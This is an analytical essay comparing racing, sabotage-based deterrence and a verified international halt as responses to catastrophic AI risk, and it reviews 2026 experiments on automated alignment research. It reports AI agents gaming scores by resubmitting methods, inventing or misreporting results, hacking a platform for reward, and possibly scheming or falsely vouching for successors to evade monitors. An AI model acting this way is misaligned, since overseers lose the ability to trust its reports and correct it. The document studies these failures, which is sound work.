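# National-security responses to catastrophic AI risk that reject a halt: racing and deterrence

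## One warning and three responses

Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies have warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war, or even human extinction. They disagree about what governments should do. Some want development of the most capable AI to stop until there is good evidence that it is safe. Others want the United States to reach the most powerful systems before China does and use its lead to manage the danger. A few want the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any rival project aimed at dominance. Advocates of the last two responses, racing and deterrence, approach AI as a national-security problem. They compare it with nuclear weapons and doubt that rival states would keep a promise to stop.

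Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The texts

The main positions took shape in six texts:

- 22 March 2023: in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
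- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, which it announced in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He made the case for an American lead over China in one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*.
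- 19 November 2024: a panel that advises Congress on China recommended a government AGI programme in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). It was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology.
- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed deterrence through threatened sabotage.
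- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length case against building superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the extinction statement. He is also the first author on the deterrence proposal, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Less than two years after the statement, they dismissed a voluntary moratorium as "more an aspiration than a viable plan".

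Signatories of the extinction statement can disagree about policy without contradiction, because it names a priority but no policy. Its aim was to "open up discussion", according to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, having already signed the pause letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) records. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it, and kept building AI. A signature is therefore evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence of what they would do about it.

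### The shared argument

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and many of their critics accept some version of the following:

1. AI systems may come to match human AI researchers.
2. AI research, with AI systems doing it, may then speed up sharply.
3. The resulting systems may escape human control, or they may give the state that controls them decisive power over every other state.
4. Either outcome could be a catastrophe.

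Estimates of when AI will match people differ by decades. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that figure and adds that expected timelines have shortened quickly since, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade. Aschenbrenner's 165-page series called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

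The argument does not require full AGI, though. An AI that excelled at AI research would be enough to set off the speed-up, even if it could not do simple physical tasks. This is roughly why Hendrycks and colleagues find the term AGI unhelpful and tell policymakers to watch three abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the fully automated process an "intelligence recursion". In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and its developer runs 10,000 copies, which by simple multiplication do the work of a million researchers. Their argument depends little on that number. They point out that a tenfold speed-up overall would already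 fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Sceptics, whose case Rendall and colleagues summarise, reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. This objection seems stronger against a sudden military advantage than against a sudden advance in software, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a country would have to build a missile shield. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly concede this when they write that, even with a superintelligence to design the shield, how fast a country could build it may depend on its existing industry.

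Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter to their survival. This can happen without anyone building a malicious machine. The difficulty is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers reward a system in training for behaviour they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers can also observe what a system does much more easily than why it does it. Rendall and colleagues cite recent evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward, from investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

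People could also lose control by handing over so many decisions to AI that taking them back would do too much harm, or one person might release an unsafeguarded agent on purpose. But *Superintelligence Strategy* is most pessimistic about the recursion. It considers losing control "highly likely and the default" if people start one at full speed, even with today's best safeguards. It gives no figures, but argues that safeguards for present systems are unreliable and that nobody can run large-scale tests of the later stages without risking the disaster itself. Others are less sure. Rendall and his co-authors quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

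If the system stays under control, it endangers whoever does not own it. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence survived, from a strategic monopoly, which would let it impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Aschenbrenner expects the larger advantage. In *Situational Awareness* he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological lead of 20 to 30 years that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. The ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people in the conflict, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks AI could also disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and mobile launchers. Rendall and his co-authors cite a counterargument from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures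 could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

Authors differ on what the catastrophe would be. The usual fear about loss of control is extinction, and about decisive power it is permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, which would end the coups and revolts that brought down earlier dictators. But he thinks the greatest existential risk is new means of mass death that AGI would help people invent and that rogue states or terrorists might obtain. These authors agree more on the outline of the warning than on its emphasis, and the emphasis affects which response makes sense, because someone who mostly fears a rival's weapons has more reason to race than someone who mostly fears losing control of AI.

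### Halting, racing and deterring

A halt stops the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day), or of superintelligence, until stated conditions are met. In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. In a verified international halt, all the states able to build such systems stop together, and each has a way to check that the others are complying. The standard objection to halting is that a less cautious party would take the lead. This objection is serious for a unilateral halt but much weaker for a verified one, where the dispute is instead about whether the checks would work and whether states would accept them.

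The signatories of the pause letter asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed. Hendrycks and colleagues criticize voluntary halts and treaties without verification, so their criticism does not refute the case for a verified halt. Aschenbrenner's objection is broader. He calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of the treaty and win everything.

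Racing is a state's deliberate policy of trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival state. Competition between companies such as OpenAI and Google is not racing in this sense. A racing state wants a lead, which is the time by which its most capable AI is ahead of its rival's. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead also helps with safety, because a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop for six months to work on alignment and still be ahead.

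The US-China Commission explicitly proposed a race, asking Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). It defined AGI as covering all cognitive domains and, in MeriTalk's version, outperforming the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition approaches superintelligence, so the Commission's goal was more ambitious than the term "AGI" suggests.

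Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by threatening a response that would make the action not worth taking. The model is nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough weapons to destroy the other, but a large arsenal alone does not deter. If one side could wipe out the other's weapons in a surprise attack, it would have a reason to strike first, and the other side, knowing this, would have a reason to strike sooner still. A second-strike capability removes this incentive because it consists of forces that can survive an attack and still devastate the attacker, such as missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find. When both sides have one, striking first is suicidal. Good defences then become dangerous, since a state with a working missile shield might strike first and block the weakened reply. The two powers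 therefore limited their own shields in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, leaving themselves exposed. AI that could track every submarine would also be destabilising because it would take away the second strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction (MAD) to AI as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A rival's superintelligence project threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the result, so the state has reason to disable it. Under MAIM, states would act while the system is still being built, whereas under MAD they threaten to retaliate after a weapon is used.

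### Four questions

People who accept the shared argument can still recommend opposite policies, because it leaves four things open.

One question is how soon advanced AI will arrive. A government that trusted the 2047 estimate would have about two decades for diplomacy. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives Aschenbrenner's much shorter schedule, in which vastly superhuman AI follows about a year after AGI and a lead of a few months could decide the outcome. Short timelines are often used to argue for racing because they leave no time to negotiate inspections, but they leave just as little time for alignment research, which is a reason not to race.

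Predicting China's behavior involves two questions: whether it would press on if the United States stopped, and whether it would do nothing if the United States raced. Aschenbrenner wants Washington to assume an all-out Chinese effort, though he says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to act against an American bid for monopoly before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing and worry that American talk of a race will start one. They also point out that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, which is awkward for his case because he also assumes that China is determined to get there itself.

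They also disagree about whether anyone can solve alignment in time. According to the same *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers it a difficult technical problem that is probably solvable with a lot of resources. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that it has no finished solution, at least for a fast recursion, because every attempt to manage the process changes what needs managing. They write that meaningful human inspection would help and would greatly slow the recursion. Yudkowsky and Soares give their answer in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, it makes no difference which country builds it first.

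The last open question is who would control the resulting AI. Aschenbrenner writes of the free world prevailing over the Chinese Communist Party, but particular people within a country would operate the system. The signatories of the pause letter objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and Rendall and his co-authors warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner partly acknowledges this danger in *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He places his hope in the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution.

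## The comparison case: a verified international halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop together, under inspection. Their book argues for this, and four of their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) specifies thresholds, deadlines and rules for the use of force. Most calls for a halt are much vaguer, so this one is the most useful to compare with racing and deterrence.

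### Why winning would not help

The book claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. It attributes this danger to how developers make these systems.

An automated process trains a modern AI by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the weights by hand to install a chosen goal, or say with any certainty how the system will act in situations unlike its training. A developer who wants an obedient superintelligence can only train for behaviour that looks obedient and hope that it carries over to new situations. If it doesn't, the system might disempower or kill people, either deliberately, for instance to stop them building a competitor, or as a side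 effect of pursuing another goal.

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the worst AI failures may appear only when the system is too capable for anyone to recover. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with the book's comparison to space missions. Engineers can test a Mars lander only in approximate conditions until it enters the planet's atmosphere, where anything they failed to anticipate may destroy it.

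Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that current training is imprecise, but weaker evidence that the imprecision would be fatal in a superintelligence. Kraus (2025) considers the book's case unsettled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

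Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to everyone, including a cautious international laboratory with no competitors. They write in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can.

The strength of this argument against racing depends on how likely catastrophe is. If the chance is close to 100%, it doesn't matter who wins. Scher and colleagues also argue from a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept. They call that risk unacceptable and note that governments guard against far less likely accidents in the nuclear industry. But at 10%, a race has a 90% chance of ending without extinction, and then it matters a great deal who won. A 10% risk is a strong reason to prefer a mutual halt to a race, but it doesn't show that a country should stop while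 its rival continues.

### Who joins and who decides

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before someone else reached the same point. Their plan therefore starts with both powers pausing together, and they would then bring in, or hold back, everyone else.

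The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority. Five seats were for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten were elected. The newer arrangement is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, since no group of smaller states could outvote them, but it also makes the agreement depend on two rivals continuing to agree.

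Other states would have a practical reason to join, because only members could own or make AI chips in quantity. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### The limits on training

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They propose these limits and describe them as best guesses:

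- Above 10²⁴ operations, training a new model is prohibited.
- Above 10²³ operations, further training of a finished model is prohibited. This covers models that people built before the agreement.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the site, must both approve the run in writing.
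- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.

The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute already used to train frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models, and the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

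The halt has no end date and might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and once strong controls on misuse are in place. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues date to October 2025, is a looser call for a prohibition. It has no thresholds, inspectors or penalties, so people who would reject this treaty could still sign the statement.

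### Finding the chips

Governments can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. To find undeclared clusters, governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers.

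The limit of 16 is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. The times below are from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | about a day | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | unclear |
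| 100 | about 4 months | may be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | about 2 years | likely to be challenging |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips might go unnoticed and could train a model past the ceiling in less than two weeks. That would be a violation but probably not a catastrophe, since dozens of existing models have already passed the ceiling. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips more than three years. A large stock of undeclared chips is a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In an appendix, they also expect the smallest clusters to remain unregistered until the second year, so the deadline looks optimistic.

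New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make those processors, though China has a growing supply chain of its own.

Inspectors would then check what the declared chips are doing. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference), so a data centre with slow cables could answer users' questions but could not train a large model. If inspectors could not check this reliably, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

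### The limits on research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms would defeat the limits on computing. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model from a training run small enough to need no permission would match the ability of one trained at today's ceiling. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. A single invention can also save years. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2.

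Members would therefore restrict research on more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so watching many of the most important people seems feasible. Detecting three people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder, and the proposal acknowledges that such small efforts are a problem.

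### Inspection and refusal

The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

However, the Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus. It has only two members, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The earlier draft required only a majority of 15 members. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the accusing country would then have to rely on its own intelligence, and could respond only with sanctions or force.

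A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. It could also face sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to treat this as a last resort, publish their reasons and the conditions for stopping, and avoid annexation or regime change. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to a member that cheated.

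A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

The proposal relies on inspections to keep the peace but accepts the possibility of war. It compares the danger of one superintelligence built outside the agreement with that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, which explains why it accepts that risk. Its precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Threatening China or the United States would be far more dangerous and therefore less believable. The paper also mentions alternatives left out of the draft, such as kill switches in each other's data centres, or chips that stop working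 unless several countries renew their licences. These might restrain a nuclear power better than air strikes, because nobody would have to attack it.

### Would states cheat?

The strongest national-security objection to a halt is that states would want the AI it forbids. The ability to break into an enemy's networks or find its submarines makes an AI both hazardous and attractive to a military. The better other states complied, the more a state would gain by cheating, since a small secret advance could put it ahead of rivals that had stopped development. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium partly for this reason.

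Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, that a country that understood the threat would not want to rush ahead, and that its leaders would sign a ban and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. They note that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies.

The example seems to deserve less weight than it gets in the book. North Korea did build the weapons, and the book argues that building a superintelligence is itself fatal. The reply also assumes that leaders will come to share the book's view. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even a government that accepted the book's claims about superintelligence could still want a somewhat better hacking system, confident that it would stop before reaching superintelligence.

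The draft handles this better because it doesn't rely on leaders being convinced once they have signed. A government that thought superintelligence would be wonderful would still need thousands of chips, and it would have to hide them from foreign intelligence agencies and its own whistleblowers. If others found the project, the government could lose the chips. Scher and colleagues say they kept the threat of force explicit partly to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit. The draft makes cheating slow, conspicuous and risky, though still possible. It would still be difficult to get the two powers to sign, and to punish either one if it broke its word.

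Delay makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues would let chips and existing models stay in use, although destroying the chips and the factories might force a cheat to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They considered this acceptable partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. A year later, Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. If models already in use can do much of the research, inspectors would have to police what people ask those models to do as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks would be more invasive and might become impossible.

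## Automated alignment research: the bet and its results

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) doubts that alignment researchers can catch up with AI without much better AI, even if a halt gave them more time. He considers alignment solvable, but he doesn't expect humans to solve it directly for a true superintelligence. He wants them to align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, then put millions of copies of those systems to work on aligning the next generation, an approach called automated alignment research.

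If he is right, stopping before those systems exist also postpones the research that would make it safe to continue. He therefore recommends speed even though he calls alignment unsolved. He wants the United States to reach this stage first and then use part of its lead to go through it more carefully.

He is also less afraid of misalignment than of the new weapons AGI might help people invent. He gives his plan a "pretty reasonable shot" of mostly working for the somewhat superhuman systems, but concedes in a footnote that, given the stakes, muddling through is "in some sense a terrible plan".

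### How the plan works

Developers steer today's models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model tries something, people rate the result, and training reinforces what they rated well. This stops working when people can't judge the result. Aschenbrenner imagines a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a security backdoor, so training couldn't discourage backdoors. A system that learned to run a business by trial and error might learn to commit fraud, because fraud can make money.

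He expects this problem to arrive as soon as AI can do AI research. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that has only just reached human level at the parts of the job it does worst will already be far better than people at coding and mathematics. He compares supervising such a system to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and supervising a true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same.

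He relies on several techniques to bridge the smaller gap:

- Scalable oversight uses AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems. An assistant might point to one suspicious line among a million, which a person could then check. Aschenbrenner expects this to help when there is too much work to check, but less when the work depends on ideas that people don't have. His example is a model that invents quantum physics while its supervisors know only Newton's.
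- Generalisation from weak supervision means training a system on easy problems that people can judge, and studying whether its good behaviour carries over to problems they can't. Aschenbrenner and his OpenAI colleagues tested an analogy by having a small model supervise a larger one. The larger model's training made up some of the gap between them, but not all of it.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Aschenbrenner considers a complete account of a superhuman model's workings a long shot. He has more hope for cruder tools, such as a lie detector that locates the internal activity associated with lying.
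- Adversarial testing includes planting faults in a model deliberately to see whether safety training removes them. Early work suggests that some faults survive.

If these techniques made the first automated researchers trustworthy, developers would give those researchers the harder problem. Aschenbrenner wants AI laboratories to be ready to devote a large fraction of their computing power to alignment during the intelligence explosion. He also wants extremely high confidence in the methods before each tenfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In case the methods fail, he would keep the systems in isolated data centres and remove dangerous biology from their training, though he thinks a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any barrier.

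All of this takes discipline, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A race could make them even less willing, and Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules governing them. Aschenbrenner's answer is to have a long lead, but a government has to decide whether to race before it knows how long its lead will be.

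### Can an untrusted system vouch for its successor?

Aschenbrenner himself raises the objection that developers would depend on AI systems for evidence about alignment without being sure that those systems were aligned. A misaligned system could help its successor escape control by falsely reporting that all was well.

The objection applies even if the AI is honest, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). In the plan they describe, people and the current AI study the next AI and estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new AI, which then joins the research on its own successor. One bad estimate, even an honest mistake, can therefore corrupt all the later ones. Convincing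 but mistaken research is worse than finding no solution, because developers would deploy a misaligned system with confidence instead of knowing that they had failed.

The usual reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. Aschenbrenner says it takes him months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. If that holds for AI research, supervisors can be less capable than the systems they supervise.

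A good deal of research is easier to check than to produce. A mathematician can check each line of a proof that she could never have found, and an engineer can run a program to see whether it works. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds on such cases in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He suggests using AI for a huge amount of empirical alignment research, and using the results to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. In a comment on the essay, he adds that people have a decent record of evaluating work in biology, physics and computer science, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism.

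The reply is much weaker when researchers have to decide what a test implies about a more capable system. As with the Mars lander, nobody can safely run the real test in advance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models and measurements of internal activity, and then judge how much they can infer from the results. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways.

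It is also hard to check whether evidence has been combined correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten studies has a 50% chance of missing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and none of them would work if it were, that chance is at least 10%. This is about a hundred times higher, even though no study contains an error when judged on its own.

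Automation could make both problems worse. Copies of one model share the same training, so they probably share the same blind spots. Training on human approval also removes only the errors people notice. Like Aschenbrenner, Bowkis and colleagues consider generalisation and scalable oversight the leading remedies, but they think both are incomplete. Researchers can't confirm that good behaviour has carried over to a task they can't grade. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and researchers don't yet have a good method for combining correlated probabilities.

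So the reply covers much of the daily work of alignment research, but not the final decision to trust a new system. Carlsmith's sequence might help by giving people better tools for that decision, but nobody has yet shown that it would be enough.

### Ten failures with a score

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested AI agents on very different kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working largely at Anthropic, gave agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model problems on which their results could be scored. The researchers picked ten familiar alignment failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), and the agents had to find training methods that reduced each one.

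For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, openly available model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. Agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and Chen and his co-authors threw out methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities.

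The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

share = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has made half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement made on each. A method therefore scored zero overall if it made no progress on one benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering a single test.

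For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that tests models in simulated conversations, showed improvements in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favors the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The humans never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and must owe something to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored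 above zero while preserving the model's general abilities, which may show how hard it is for anyone to get a training method right the first time.

Another 60 runs were a better test of whether the agents needed human guidance. An agent started from a human idea in half of them and chose its own direction in the rest. The human ideas made no clear difference.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any failure. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could do more damage.

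In the main experiment, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained, the reverse of the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind. A smaller trial came closer to his scenario by having Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the gap between the two models was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit used to judge its success. The trial therefore provides weak evidence about systems far more capable than their trainers and none about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

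The experiment also complicates the argument for speed. One H200 performs at most a few times 10¹⁸ operations in half an hour, thousands of times below the level at which the MIRI treaty would require permission. The agents also ran on an existing model. Researchers could therefore do a lot of this work during a halt, though without the smarter systems that Aschenbrenner thinks they will eventually need.

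### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on much less well-defined problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent, running on Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model usage and more for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

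They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ideas. But they gave up on promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

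Reviews from other AI systems were available to the agents throughout. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. AI seems to have been better here at checking research than at doing it. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about that conclusion, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

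Some results were encouraging for Aschenbrenner's plan. The agents dropped attractive claims when their experiments failed to support them, and the log review found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, as they acknowledge. A repeat of the tabular-data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, so the result probably isn't specific to one model. It may still become outdated quickly, because Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time and developers have released stronger ones since.

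The experiment is better evidence of what agents can do than of how well people can check them. The graders had spent months on these questions and understood them better than the agents did. They found the agents' writing impenetrable and the conclusions unsupported. Bowkis and colleagues fear the opposite case, polished work with errors that even experts miss, which this experiment couldn't produce.

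Both experiments suggest that mid-2026 agents are much better at raising a score than at deciding what is worth measuring. This is a problem for the plan because capability research has more trustworthy scores than alignment research, so automation might speed up capability research first. Aschenbrenner mentions this possibility, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. If so, an intelligence explosion would widen the gap that automated alignment research was supposed to close, unless developers held capability research back.

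### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Aschenbrenner thought the first AGIs might well reason this way too, which would make serious alignment failures relatively easy to catch. He suggested legible reasoning as a possible red line for developers. But he expected models to have stopped reasoning in words by the end of the intelligence explosion, because reasoning through internal states would be more efficient. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers raised similar doubts, calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

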